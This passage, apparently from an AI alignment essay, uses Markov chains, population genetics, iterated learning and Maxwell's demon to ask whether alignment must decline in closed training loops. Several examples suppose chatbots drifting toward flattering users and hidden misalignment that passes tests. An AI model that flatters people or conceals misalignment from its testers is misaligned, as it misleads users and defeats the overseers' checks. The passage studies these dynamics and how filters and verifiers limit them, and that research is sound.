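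All of this is consistent with the data processing inequality, which concerns a different quantity. Zenil and colleagues make a parallel argument without using epiplexity. They say that the inequality "sets a ceiling; it does not choose an empirical method". Their eight-box example illustrates what they call accessible information, the most that any procedure within a given computing budget can extract from fixed evidence.

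They also tested this on 48 sequences of ones and zeros, each produced by a hidden rule. Their programs were given the first 16 bits of a sequence and had to predict the next 64. One program averaged the predictions of every rule that fitted the 16 bits, and its accuracy improved as they included rules with longer descriptions, up to a limit of 26 bits. It reached 75%, compared with 54% for a small neural network trained on the same 16 bits. Part of the difference arose because the program had a list of 11,250 candidate rules that included the right one, while the network had no such list. But the program improved with a higher length limit because it searched more of that list, without any new evidence about the sequence.

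A closed loop may therefore start well below its ceiling and become more aligned for a long time by working out the consequences of what it already contains. The same computation may also make it less aligned. For example, a chatbot that knows a good deal about how people respond to flattery can work out how to flatter them more effectively without any outside information. Epiplexity would rise in this case too, since, as Finzi and colleagues say, it does not measure whether the structure a model learns is relevant to any particular task.

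## Conditions under which drift goes one way

The data processing inequality limits how much information a closed loop can contain about people's wishes, but within that limit the loop may become either more or less aligned. To show that alignment moves only one way, we need a theorem that fixes the direction of change. Several theorems do this, and the statistical version of the second law for a gas is a special case of one of them.

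### The second law for Markov chains

Suppose a system's next state depends only on its present one, and the rules that link them never change. Let μₜ be the probability distribution over its states at round t, and let ρ be a stationary distribution. Then

D(μₜ₊₁||ρ) ≤ D(μₜ||ρ).

The divergence from ρ never increases, wherever the system starts. *Elements of Information Theory* (Cover and Thomas, 2006) presents this as a general form of the second law, and *Which Processes Satisfy the Second Law?* (Cover) gives a short proof.

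To prove the inequality above, we compare two copies of the chain, one with distribution μₜ and the other with distribution ρ. We can split the divergence between their joint distributions of present and next states in two ways. It equals the divergence between the present states plus the average divergence between the next states given the present one. The second term is zero because both copies have the same transition probabilities. The joint divergence also equals the divergence between the next states plus the average divergence between the present states given the next one, which can't be negative. The divergence between the next states therefore can't exceed the divergence between the present ones. Since the second copy still has distribution ρ after the step, this proves the inequality.

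For example, when the machine from the first section starts with a 50% chance of working and settles towards 75%, its divergence from ρ falls from 0.21 bits to 0.08, 0.03 and 0.01 over the next three days. *Notes on the KL-divergence between a Markov chain and its equilibrium distribution* (Murray and Salakhutdinov, 2008) points out that the reverse divergence, D(ρ||μₜ), never rises either.

Entropy is less well behaved. It never falls from any starting point only if the uniform distribution, which gives every state the same probability, is stationary. If there are m states and ρ is uniform, then

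D(μₜ||ρ) = log m − H(μₜ),

so entropy can't fall because the divergence can't rise. If the uniform distribution isn't stationary, we can start the chain there. Entropy is then at its maximum of log m, the next step moves the chain to some other distribution, and every other distribution has lower entropy.

Cover asked whether the second law was peculiar to physics or common to most random processes. He found that the usual version, about entropy, holds only for this special class of chains, while the version about divergence holds for all chains. *Relative entropy in biological systems* (2015) reviews similar theorems for chemical reactions and evolving populations, each with its own conditions.

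The theorem concerns ρ, not π*, and this matters for alignment. A loop that starts with bad models will tend to improve if ρ gives most of its weight to models whose outputs match π*, but a loop that starts with good models will tend to get worse if ρ gives most of its weight to models that flatter their users. The same proof covers both cases, so we can't use it to determine which one we are in.

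The theorem also shows that the counting argument assumes ρ is uniform over configurations. If it is, the share of configurations that are aligned equals the long-run probability of being aligned. ρ is uniform over the equal-sized cells of an isolated gas, but not necessarily over the configurations of a model trained by gradient descent.

### Two states, two rates

The simplest model of drift has only two states. In each round an aligned system becomes misaligned with probability u, and a misaligned system recovers with probability v. If aₜ is the aligned share of a large group of such systems, then

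aₜ₊₁ = (1 − u)aₜ + v(1 − aₜ).

Failures and recoveries balance when the share is v/(u + v), so the share stays the same there. Each round multiplies the distance from that value by 1 − u − v. If u + v is less than 1, the share moves towards that value every round and never passes it.

Suppose u is 0.01 and v is 0.09. The balance is then at 90% aligned, and a group's distance from it shrinks by a tenth each round. A group that starts fully aligned falls to 99%, then 98.1%, and reaches 91.2% after 20 rounds. A group that starts at 50% rises to 54%, then 57.6%, and reaches 85.1% after 20 rounds. The same rules make the first group less aligned and the second more aligned, so someone who studied only the first might wrongly conclude that alignment always declines under these rules.

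Individual systems switch between aligned and misaligned even when the group moves steadily. Once 900 out of 1,000 systems are aligned, about nine become misaligned and nine recover in each round. On average, a system stays aligned for 100 rounds at a time and misaligned for about 11.

If there is no recovery (v = 0) and u is still 0.01, the aligned share of a group that starts fully aligned is 0.99ᵗ after t rounds. The share falls to 37% after 100 rounds and 0.7% after 500, and it approaches zero. Even a small chance of recovery keeps the share above zero in the long run, though it may still end up very low. With v at 0.0001, it levels off at about 1%.

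Anyone who argues that alignment must eventually disappear therefore has to show that recovery is impossible, or that its rate shrinks towards zero. The gas isn't a model for this, because its molecules can all gather on one side again, however rarely.

If u + v is more than 1, the aligned share overshoots ρ. Suppose u is 0.9 and v is 0.8, perhaps because each round of retraining overcorrects for the last. The aligned share of a fully aligned group then falls to 10%, rises to 73% and falls to 29%, though it gets closer to ρ each time. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) uses the same two-state chain to describe a language that changes as one generation learns it from another. It also notes that the chain alternates forever if u and v are both 1, and that each system stays in its starting state if both are 0.

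In a closed loop, the chances of a model switching between acts also can't depend on which act is safe. Suppose a model does either A or B at any given time, and people regard only one of these as safe. If it switches from A to B with probability 0.01 and from B to A with probability 0.09, it ends up doing A 90% of the time. It is then aligned 90% of the time if A is safe, but only 10% if B is safe. If A and B are equally likely to be the safe act, the average is 50%, the same as for a model with no information about which act is safe. Engineers can do better by choosing the switching rules with the safe act in mind, for instance by building a frozen constitution into the training procedure.

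### When the two states are really groups

A real model has far more than two configurations, and a tester who records only "aligned" or "misaligned" sorts them into two groups. Cover warns that such grouping can destroy the Markov property, so that the next group depends on more than the current one. The steady movement of the two-state model may then disappear.

Suppose misalignment in an AI system begins as a hidden fault, which later becomes visible, and developers repair only visible faults. In each round, half the aligned systems develop a hidden fault, half the hidden faults become visible, and developers repair half the visible ones. In the long run, a third of the systems are aligned, a third have hidden faults, and a third have visible faults. The table shows how a group of systems that all start aligned changes over time.

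| Round | Aligned | Hidden fault | Visible fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 25% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 4 | 31.3% | 31.3% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 34.4% | 31.3% | 34.4% |

The aligned share falls to 25% and then rises, because systems that fail early take time to pass through both faulty stages. This happens even though the rules never change and every rate is moderate.

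The divergence theorem still holds for the three stages, but it can fail for the two groups. Take 300 systems, of which 100 are aligned and 200 have hidden faults. The tester sees a third of them aligned, which is the long-run share, so the divergence between the two groups and their long-run values is zero. In the next round only 50 are aligned, so the divergence rises. If the 200 faults had been visible instead, 150 systems would have been aligned in the next round, so test scores that start at the same value can move in opposite directions.

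According to Ebtekar and Hutter, much of thermodynamics seems to need the Markov assumption. Physicists choose a gas's cells to suit that assumption, but nobody chooses the categories of an alignment test for that purpose. Hidden misalignment fits the assumption especially poorly, since by definition it looks like alignment to the tester but leads to different behavior afterwards.

### A loop that copies its own samples

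The two-state model takes the rates as given. For some training loops, we can instead work out how the model changes from the training procedure. Suppose a model is a list of outputs with a frequency for each. In each round it generates N outputs, and the next model uses the frequencies in that sample. Riis (2026) shows in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* that this is exactly the Wright–Fisher process, the standard population genetics model of how genes spread or disappear by chance alone.

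Let V be the probability that two outputs drawn from the model differ, which is 1 − Σp², where p is the frequency of each output. Zenil and colleagues use it as a measure of variety. To see what happens to it, draw two outputs from the next model. With probability 1/N both are copies of the same item in the sample, so they match. Otherwise they are copies of two separate items, which differ with probability V. On average, then, each round multiplies V by

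1 − 1/N.

With samples of 1,000, expected variety halves in about 693 rounds, and with samples of 10,000 in about 6,931. Given enough rounds, every such loop ends up repeating a single output forever. The expected loss per round shrinks along with V and is zero once the model has only one output, so there is no fixed amount of variety that every round must remove.

On average, this process doesn't change the frequency of any output, as in the sampling example in the previous section, even though it looks like a one-way law of decay. The same is true of any set of outputs, so if s is the current share of safe outputs, the expected share in the next round is also s, however small the sample.

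Suppose a chatbot gives good replies A and B 45% of the time each and a harmful reply C 10% of the time. An ideal chatbot would give A and B 49.5% of the time each and C 1% of the time. The first chatbot trains repeatedly on its own samples until it gives only one reply. Each reply's chance of being the one left equals its initial frequency, because training doesn't change its frequency on average. So 45% of these training loops end with A, 45% with B and 10% with C.

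| Average over many loops | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Share of safe replies | 90% | 90% |
| Variety, V | 0.585 | 0 |
| D(P\|\|π*) | 0.21 bits | 1.58 bits |

The expected divergence from the ideal rises because divergence is a convex function of the frequencies, so chance moves of equal size up and down increase it on average. In the direction shown, D(P||π*), the rise in each round equals the expected loss of Shannon entropy. The other direction, D(π*||P), also rises, and its average is infinite after one round because the sample may miss a reply that π* includes. This doesn't happen in real networks, which give every possible reply a nonzero probability.

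Whether this loop loses alignment depends on the measure. The average divergence from π* grows every round, but the average share of safe replies stays the same. Neither average describes a typical loop very well. Nine loops in ten end up giving no harmful replies, which is better than where they started, and the other one ends up giving only harmful replies.

The share s of safe replies in a single loop does change at random. Its variance grows by s(1 − s)/N in one round, so with N = 1,000 samples a share of 90% typically moves by about one percentage point. After 100 rounds the typical distance from 90% is about nine points. Riis also considers loops that replace only a fraction α of the text each round, which multiplies the one-round variance by α², so replacing a tenth of the text reduces it a hundredfold. In all of these loops, the random changes favor neither good nor bad replies on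 average. A filter would favor some replies over others, and could raise or lower the share of safe replies.

In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, Xu, He and Cheng (2025) found an even sharper difference between the average and the typical loop. In one example, each model estimates the variance of a bell curve with a known mean, generates n numbers from the fitted curve, and passes them to the next model. With n = 100, the expected squared error after 100 rounds is 6.2 times the square of the true variance, and it grows without limit. Yet the estimated variance almost certainly shrinks to zero. A few loops with enormous estimates make the average grow, while nearly all the others lose their variety.

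Xu and colleagues also show that training on synthetic data sometimes brings an estimate closer to the truth. If a model estimates the mean of a bell curve from real data and a second model re-estimates it from an equally large synthetic sample, the second estimate is closer about 35% of the time. They also show that the accumulated error stays finite if the samples grow fast enough. If the first synthetic sample is twice the size of the real one and each later sample is twice the size of the last, the expected squared error of the estimated mean never exceeds twice its value after training on the real data. However, the samples soon become very large, and the tenth would be 1,024 times the size of the real one.

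Trained neural networks don't copy frequencies exactly. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, found that networks that generate sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen, so they lost variety more slowly than the formula predicts. An image generator concentrated on its most common outputs and lost variety faster. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) found that the small language model OPT-125m lost more rare words than predicted in the first round and fewer afterwards. The formula is therefore best treated as a baseline. If a network consistently favours some outputs, the average share of safe ones can also change, in a direction the formula doesn't predict.

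### Learners with a prior

In iterated learning, each learner learns a language from the previous learner's utterances and then produces utterances for the next. Linguists developed the model to explain how languages change, but it also describes a sequence of AI models in which each trains on the previous model's outputs. Griffiths and Kalish analysed learners who follow Bayes' rule. Each starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible language, and updates these probabilities using the utterances it hears. It then picks a language at random according to the updated probabilities.

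They proved that, as long as the chain can reach every language, the probability of each language converges to its prior probability, whatever language the first learner heard. The prior influences every learner directly, while the original language affects later learners only through a chain of imperfect samples. The prior is therefore the ρ of this chain. If a learner's language is drawn from the prior, the next learner's probabilities, after updating on that learner's utterances, average out to the prior again.

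Suppose a chatbot can be either cautious or flattering. Each new chatbot sees one reply from its predecessor, which reflects the predecessor's character 90% of the time, and its prior probability for caution is 80%. That probability rises to 97% after a cautious reply and falls to 31% after a flattering one. In the resulting two-state model, the probability of switching from caution to flattery is u = 0.094, and the probability of switching back is v = 0.374. The chance of caution therefore converges to 0.374/0.468, or 80%. Over the first two generations, it falls to 91% and then 86% from a cautious start, and rises to 37% and then 57% from a flattering start. If each chatbot saw more replies, the chance of caution would converge more slowly to the same value.

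Iterated learning causes a decline if the learners' prior is worse than the starting behaviour, and an improvement if it is better. This gives one plausible reason to expect some decline in practice. If engineers have tuned a model to behave well, and each successor starts from an untuned base model, the successors may drift back towards the base model's behaviour, but no further.

The result also depends on how the learners choose. If each chatbot has an 80% prior for caution and always adopts the more probable character after seeing one reply, the outcome depends on how reliable replies are. When replies reflect the predecessor's character 90% of the time, each chatbot follows the reply and misreads its predecessor 10% of the time in either direction, so the chance of caution converges to 50%. When replies reflect that character only 70% of the time, one flattering reply is too weak to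 overcome the prior, and every chatbot becomes cautious.

Neural networks may not closely resemble any of these learners. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) describes them as far from ideal Bayesian learners, and warns that a chain of them may gradually forget the true distribution of the data rather than settle at a sensible prior. The two outcomes lie on a continuum, since *Neutral evolution* (2011) explains how Florencia Reali and Griffiths derived a form of genetic drift from Bayesian iterated learning. Loosely speaking, the learner in the copying loop has no prior of its own, so nothing can bring back an output that the sample missed.

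A system can move steadily towards ρ while one of its properties rises and then falls. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested iterated learning with two language models of 7 billion parameters, fine-tuning the same base model on each generation's text. They measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. The score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Someone who saw only the later generations might have inferred a law that the score can only fall.

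Engineers can also resist the pull of the prior. According to *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016), a chain with training sessions of fixed length soon stops learning anything new, but a different training scheme can keep most of the probability on the original hypotheses. That scheme can't guarantee that each hypothesis keeps its original probability.

### Muller's ratchet

Muller's ratchet, named after the geneticist Hermann Muller, is a well-known biological example of decline without recovery. In a population that reproduces asexually, offspring inherit all their parent's harmful mutations and sometimes acquire new ones. Selection removes many of the worst-affected individuals, but in a finite population the small group with the fewest mutations may still die out by chance. If no later mutation reverses or makes up for an earlier one, the population can't recover. The group with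 the next fewest mutations becomes the best, and eventually it dies out by chance too.

The speed depends on how many individuals are in the best group. Goyal, Balick and colleagues (2011), in *Rare beneficial mutations can halt Muller's ratchet*, give its average size as

N × e^(−U/s),

where N is the population, U is the number of harmful mutations per individual per generation, and s is the fraction by which each one reduces fitness. With N = 10,000, U = 0.1 and s = 0.02, the best group has about 67 members and may last a while. If s is only 0.01, the formula gives less than half an individual, so the group will usually be absent. Mild mutations are more dangerous in this respect because selection is slower to remove them.

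Under the ratchet, the number of mutations in the best surviving group can never fall. The population's average fitness can still rise for a few generations whenever selection happens to remove the weakest members, so not every measure of quality declines steadily. The lecture notes *Population Genetics and Evolution* (2018) describe the loss of the mutation-free group as an absorbing state, which the process can enter but never leave. This corresponds to v = 0 in the two-state model. Sex can halt the ratchet, since two parents with mutations in different places can have a child that inherits none of them.

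Gilestro compares Muller's ratchet to the irreversible part of model collapse. In the copying loop, an output that disappears from the sample never comes back, so the number of different outputs can never rise. Gilestro limits the comparison to this irreversibility because the simulation doesn't include harmful mutations that keep arising. Another difference matters for alignment, because a copying loop can permanently lose harmful outputs as well as good ones, whereas Muller's ratchet destroys the best genotypes.

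Goyal and colleagues found that surprisingly few beneficial mutations are enough to stop the ratchet. As a population becomes less well adapted, there are more ways for a mutation to improve it, so beneficial mutations become more common until they offset the harmful ones. A population that starts out better or worse adapted than this moves toward the balance, much as the two groups in the two-state model approached 90% from either side.

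How much recovery is needed to stop the decline depends on the model's assumptions. *Rare beneficial mutations cannot halt Muller's ratchet in spatial populations* (2018) finds that when organisms compete only with their neighbours, the rate of beneficial mutations must exceed a critical value. *Finite genome size can halt Muller's ratchet* shows that the decline can stop without any reverse mutations if selection is strong and the number of genes that can go wrong is finite.

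Recovery may be possible even when it seems ruled out, as the Amazon molly, an all-female fish that reproduces by cloning, illustrates. Simulations of the ratchet predicted that the species would die out within 10,000 years, but it has existed for about 100,000. Biologists have found a likely reason (LMU Munich, 2026). The fish's cells sometimes overwrite a stretch of DNA on one chromosome with the matching stretch from its partner. Where a recent mutation was involved, this process restored the older version in 178,605 cases and spread the mutation in only 16,801, which suggests that selection favours fish with the restored version. The fish recovers information from a copy it already carries, without genes from another fish. A closed training loop that keeps a frozen copy of an earlier model could recover in a similar way.

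### Sufficient conditions for a one-way decline

The theorems support three different claims of one-way decline, and each needs its own conditions. The simplest claim is that an individual system never regains its alignment, so that the aligned share of any group can only fall. It requires one condition, and a second is enough to take the share to zero:

1. *A misaligned system never recovers.* With a recovery rate of 0.09, a misaligned system becomes aligned again after about 11 rounds on average.
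2. *The chance of failure stays above some fixed positive value.* If it is 1% in the first round and halves in each later one, about 98% of the systems stay aligned forever.

If systems can recover, the aligned share of a large group still never rises, and levels off at v/(u + v), when all of the following hold:

1. *The chances of failure and recovery depend only on whether a system is aligned now.* When faults begin hidden and later become visible, the share can fall to 25% and then rise above 34%.
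2. *Those chances stay the same in every round.* If recovery is impossible for 100 rounds and then has a probability of 0.09, a share that has fallen to 37% rises towards 90%.
3. *u + v is no more than 1.* With u at 0.9 and v at 0.8, the share falls from 100% to 10% and then rises to 73%.
4. *The share starts above v/(u + v).* With u at 0.01 and v at 0.09, a share that starts at 50% rises towards 90%.

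Finally, the average divergence from π* rises in a loop that trains on its own samples, until only one output is left, under these conditions:

1. *On average, every output keeps its present frequency in the next model.* If the chatbot in the example discards every harmful reply and trains on a very large sample of the rest, its divergence falls from 0.21 bits to about 0.01.
2. *The sample is finite.* With an unlimited sample the next model is an exact copy, and the divergence stays the same.
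3. *Alignment means closeness to the whole of π\*.* If it means the share of safe replies, the average stays at 90% in every round.
4. *The claim is about an average over many loops.* In a single loop the harmful reply may be the first to disappear, and the loop's divergence may then be lower than at the start.

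## Maxwell's demon and the filtering of training data

A model trained repeatedly on its own samples drifts at random, because nothing in the process favours one output over another. Filtering the samples before training can give the process a direction. Wang and colleagues propose using an outside verifier as the filter, and they compare it to Maxwell's demon. Physicists have worked out how much a demon can achieve with a given amount of information, and part of their answer applies to training data.

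### Sorting molecules

James Clerk Maxwell's demon, proposed in the 1860s, guards a trapdoor between two halves of a box of gas and lets fast molecules through in one direction and slow ones in the other. One half becomes hotter and the other colder, although the demon does no work on the gas. Ford (2015), in *Maxwell's demon and the management of ignorance in stochastic thermodynamics*, explains that an engine could run on the temperature difference and lift a weight, and heat from the surroundings could then warm the gas back to where it started. Repeating the cycle would turn heat from a single source entirely into work, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. Maxwell thought the law was true only on average.

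A device that sorts molecules without observing them doesn't work. Marian Smoluchowski considered a hole ringed with hairs, all combed towards one side so that molecules would pass more easily that way. As Zurek recounts in *Algorithmic Randomness, Physical Entropy, Measurements, and the Demon of Choice*, Smoluchowski pointed out that heat moves the hairs too, so at a uniform temperature molecules pass equally easily in both directions.

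In 1929 Leo Szilard worked out what observing a molecule is worth, using a box that holds only one. The box sits in surroundings at temperature T. The demon slides a partition into the middle and looks to see which half contains the molecule. It then lets the molecule push the partition into the empty half and lift a weight, while heat flows in to keep the temperature steady. When the molecule has the whole box again, the demon removes the partition and starts over. One molecule in a volume V exerts a pressure of kT/V, so as its volume doubles it does work

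W = kT ln 2.

The demon learned one bit (left or right), so one bit seems to let it extract kT ln 2 of work, which is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin.

### Where the demon pays

Bennett's *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* argues that the demon must dissipate energy when it clears its memory for the next cycle. For some decades, many physicists had thought the dissipation came from observing the molecule. Léon Brillouin, for example, gave the demon a torch, which used more energy than the engine gained. Bennett argues that observation need not dissipate energy, because recording the molecule's position only copies a value into a blank memory, and a slow enough mechanism can do and undo this with almost no waste.

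Rolf Landauer had worked out in 1961 what erasing a bit requires. Erasure turns two possible states, left and right, into a single blank one. By Liouville's theorem, the range of possible states of the memory and its surroundings together can't shrink, so if the memory's range halves, the range of its surroundings must at least double. Usually this means that the memory gives off at least kT ln 2 of heat for each bit. Suppose the memory is a one-molecule box whose blank state is "left". The demon can reset it, whatever it holds, by taking out the partition and pushing the molecule into the left half. That takes kT ln 2 of work, the same amount the engine gained.

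John Earman and John Norton described a demon that seems to avoid this step. It runs one program if the molecule is on the left and another if it is on the right. The second program runs only when the memory holds "right", so it can finish by switching the memory to "left", which dissipates no heat when the value is known. If looking dissipated no heat either, the demon would break the second law, so they concluded that looking must dissipate heat. Bennett replied that both programs return to the same first instruction with the memory in the same state, so no record remains of which one ran. Merging two histories like this dissipates as much heat as erasing a bit.

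Earman and Norton's other objection is harder to answer. If we assume that the second law applies to the demon as well as to the gas, the demon must fail, and we don't need Landauer's principle to show this. If we don't assume it, we have no grounds for the principle. Bennett thinks this is the best of the objections. He accepts that the principle is in a sense a "straightforward consequence or restatement of the Second Law", but still finds it useful for explaining why the demon fails. That is a fair defence, though it means the demon's failure is not independent evidence for the law.

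Ford raises another objection, that a demon with enough blank memory could keep turning heat into work and put off clearing the memory forever, which Ford compares to "a perpetual loan from the Bank of Negative Entropy". Zurek answers that blank memory is itself a resource, like a supply of something very cold, and the demon uses it up. At 300 kelvin, a blank gigabyte would yield at most 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ joules. Ebtekar and Hutter avoid the difficulty by always counting the memory's entropy together with the gas's. If the demon copies the state of the gas into its memory and uses the copy to tidy the gas, the disorder moves into the memory, and the total entropy doesn't fall at any step.

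Ford himself holds that a measurement takes more work, on average, than the demon can recover by using the result. *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025) also attributes the demon's failure to measurement. So physicists agree that operating the demon requires work, but they still disagree about which step requires it.

### What a bit can buy

In 2008 Takahiro Sagawa and Masahito Ueda gave a general limit for demons, including those that make mistakes. The average work a demon can extract at temperature T satisfies

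W ≤ −ΔF + kT I,

where ΔF is the change in the system's free energy and I is the mutual information between the system and the measurement, in nats. Over a complete cycle ΔF is zero, so the demon gets at most kT I.

Suppose Szilard's demon misreads the molecule's position one time in ten. Its reading then carries 0.53 bits, or 0.37 nats. It can't push the partition all the way, because if it were wrong it would have to compress the molecule into zero volume. It gets the most work on average by moving the partition until the side where it believes the molecule is has 90% of the box. When it is right it gains kT ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59kT, and when it is wrong it loses kT ln(0.5/0.1), or 1.61kT. Its average gain is 0.37kT, exactly the limit set by the information in its reading.

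Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a similar result for controllers of any kind. An open-loop controller acts without looking at the system, and a closed-loop controller looks first. (Engineers' "closed loop" is therefore nearly the opposite of a closed learning loop, because it depends on feedback.) The entropy that a controller can remove with feedback satisfies

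ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C),

where ΔH_open is the most it could remove without looking, and I(X;C) is the information that its own state C carries about the system's state X. Each bit it measures therefore removes at most one extra bit of entropy.

Suppose the system is a switch that is equally likely to be on or off, and the controller can only flip it or leave it alone. Without looking, the controller can't reduce the uncertainty about the switch's position. If the controller looks, it can flip the switch whenever the switch is on, which removes the one bit of uncertainty. But if the controller also has a button that turns the switch off whatever its position, it can remove that bit without looking. Training is often more like the button. Engineers can make a chatbot's answers perfectly predictable by training it to repeat one sentence, without learning anything about what people want.

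Controlling some systems requires a steady supply of information. If a chaotic system doubles the range of its possible positions at every step regardless of what the controller does, the controller has to measure at least one bit per step to hold the system in place. This resembles the claim that safety needs continuous oversight, but it applies only where the system's own motion keeps adding uncertainty, so a model that copies itself perfectly would not need a steady supply of information.

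The theorem covers a single action. *Thermodynamics of feedback controlled systems* (2008) calculates the reduction in entropy for a controller that acts repeatedly. The information from successive measurements can't just be added together, because reading the same gauge a second time may reveal nothing new.

### The verifier as a demon

Wang and colleagues' verifier would remove unsafe or false samples from the agents' interactions before the next round of training. They suggest two versions. One applies fixed rules, such as keyword filters and checks against a stored knowledge base. It is fast and cheap but misses risks the rules don't cover. In the other, people review some of the data, which is slower but catches more.

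The limit in bits still applies to both versions. Like any outside signal, a verdict adds only information about people's wishes that the model doesn't already contain, and a yes-or-no verdict can't add more than one bit. It adds less if the answer is predictable. If the verifier rejects 1% of samples, each verdict adds at most about 0.081 bits on average, so 10,000 verdicts add at most about 810 bits. Fixed rules, such as a frozen constitution, can also add only a limited amount in total, whereas human reviewers can keep supplying new judgements.

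However, a limit on information does not limit how much a model can improve. Suppose a model contains two complete policies, one that people want and one that they don't, and follows the wrong one. A single verdict could supply the one bit needed to switch policies and change every answer the model gives.

The demon's need for energy does not carry over to filtering training data. Wang and colleagues describe the resources spent on verification as "an external energy source" that lowers the system's entropy. At kT ln 2 per bit, 10,000 verdicts would require 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, and a phone battery holds about 10²¹ times as much. In Bennett's account, the demon must use energy when it clears its memory, but whether a verifier deletes its records has no effect on training. The demon needs energy because total entropy can't fall, so if the gas loses entropy, something else must gain it. Alignment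 has no such total, so when a verifier deletes a harmful reply, harm doesn't have to appear anywhere else.

Entropy is a property of a distribution, not of a single reply, so Wang and colleagues are also wrong to call unsafe samples "high-entropy". The nearest equivalent for one reply is its surprisal, −log p, which is high if the model rarely gives that reply. If a chatbot flatters its users 90% of the time and corrects them 10% of the time, flattery has a surprisal of 0.15 bits and correction 3.3 bits, so a filter that removed the more surprising reply would remove the correction and keep the flattery.

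Removing harmful replies can also raise a model's entropy. If a chatbot gives one harmful reply 90% of the time and ten good replies 1% of the time each, its entropy is 0.80 bits. Without the harmful reply, its entropy is 3.3 bits.

### A demon that keeps only its successes

A strict filter discards most of its input. Zurek analyses a physical counterpart, the "demon of choice", which uses only the rare measurements that yield a lot of work and tries to undo the rest without expending any work.

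Suppose the demon's partition cuts off one-eighth of the box. If the molecule is in that compartment, the space it occupies can double three times, which yields 3 units of work, where a unit is kT ln 2. Erasing the one-bit record takes 1 unit. If the demon could undo the measurement without doing any work whenever the molecule was in the larger compartment, it would gain a net 2 units one time in eight, or 0.25 units per attempt on average, and break the second law.

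Zurek shows that it can't, because it has to record whether each attempt succeeded and eventually erase that record too. Even when fully compressed, the record takes an average of 0.54 bits per attempt, while the successes yield an average of only 0.375 units of work per attempt.

The same arithmetic applies to a filter that accepts one sample in eight. An accepted sample narrows the possibilities by a factor of eight, or 3 bits, but the filter has to judge eight samples on average to find one, and those verdicts carry up to 4.3 bits. The information that stricter selection can add is therefore still limited by the information in the verdicts.

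### Retraining on what people choose

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when the same filter acts in every round. Image generators such as Midjourney show a user several pictures, the user picks one to enlarge, and some datasets for training later models contain only the enlarged pictures. In the mathematical version, each output x has a fixed reward r(x), and the user picks it from K candidates with probability proportional to e^r(x). The next model then learns the distribution of the picks exactly. When K is very large,

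pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) e^r(x) / Eₜ[e^r],

where Eₜ[e^r] is the average of e^r over the present model's outputs.

Suppose a chatbot starts out giving replies A and B equally often. If e^r is 2 for A and 1 for B, where r is the reward, the odds of A double in every round.

| Round | Odds of A to B | Share of A | Average of e^r | Variance of e^r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:1 | 50% | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 2:1 | 67% | 1.67 | 0.22 |
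| 2 | 4:1 | 80% | 1.80 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 8:1 | 89% | 1.89 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 16:1 | 94% | 1.94 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 32:1 | 97% | 1.97 | 0.03 |

The average of e^r rises in every round, and it rises less as the variance shrinks. This is easy to prove when K is large. Selection multiplies the weight of each output by e^r/E[e^r], so the new average is E[e^(2r)]/E[e^r], which equals the old average plus the variance divided by the old average. For any K, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the rise is at least

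((K − 1)/K) × Var[e^r] / e^(r*),

where r* is the highest reward among the outputs that the first model can produce. With four candidates to choose from, for example, A goes from 50% to 63% in the first round instead of 67%. The average keeps rising until every remaining output has the reward r*, and at that point the variance is zero.

The loop removes variety in reward, but not necessarily all variety. If two replies tie for the highest reward, both remain, in the same ratio as before. The loop also can't produce a better reply that the first model never gives.

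Ferbach and colleagues connect this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to tune chatbots. That method trains a model to earn high rewards but penalises it for moving away from its starting distribution. When K is large, t rounds of selection produce the same distribution as that method with a penalty weight of 1/t. The pull towards the starting model therefore weakens as the loop runs, and after five rounds the equivalent weight is 0.2.

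This one-way law does hold for a learning system. The states are distributions of outputs, the quantity is the average of e^r, and the assumptions are a fixed reward and perfect learning. But whether the quantity tracks what we care about depends entirely on the filter. If A is an honest reply, the chatbot becomes 97% honest in five rounds, but the same proof shows that it becomes 97% flattering if A is flattery and users prefer flattery.

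A filter can also have effects that nobody chose. Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as planes, cats and trucks. When the reward was a classifier's probability that a picture showed a plane, the generator ended up making only planes, as the theorem predicts. In another test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it recognised. This reward wasn't meant to favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions became steadily more unequal.

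Mixing in outside data limits the effect. In the two-reply example, suppose half of each round's data comes from a fixed set in which A and B are equally common. The share of A then rises to 58%, 62% and 63%, and levels off at 64%. Ferbach and colleagues saw a similar effect when they mixed in real pictures. The classes stayed roughly equal, while the average reward rose for a time and then levelled off.

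### Hostile users and changing tastes

The users who filter the data may not want the model to improve. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that hires people to make bad choices on a rival's platform. Honest users still push the average of e^r up in proportion to its variance. Hostile users push it up or down depending on the covariance between their rewards and those of honest users. If the covariance is negative, the average may fall, so the theorem no longer guarantees improvement.

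In the two-reply example, suppose hostile users favour B as strongly as honest users favour A. If fewer than a third of the users are hostile, A's share still rises to 100%. If 40% are hostile, A's share levels off at 80%, and if 60% are hostile, it levels off at 20%.

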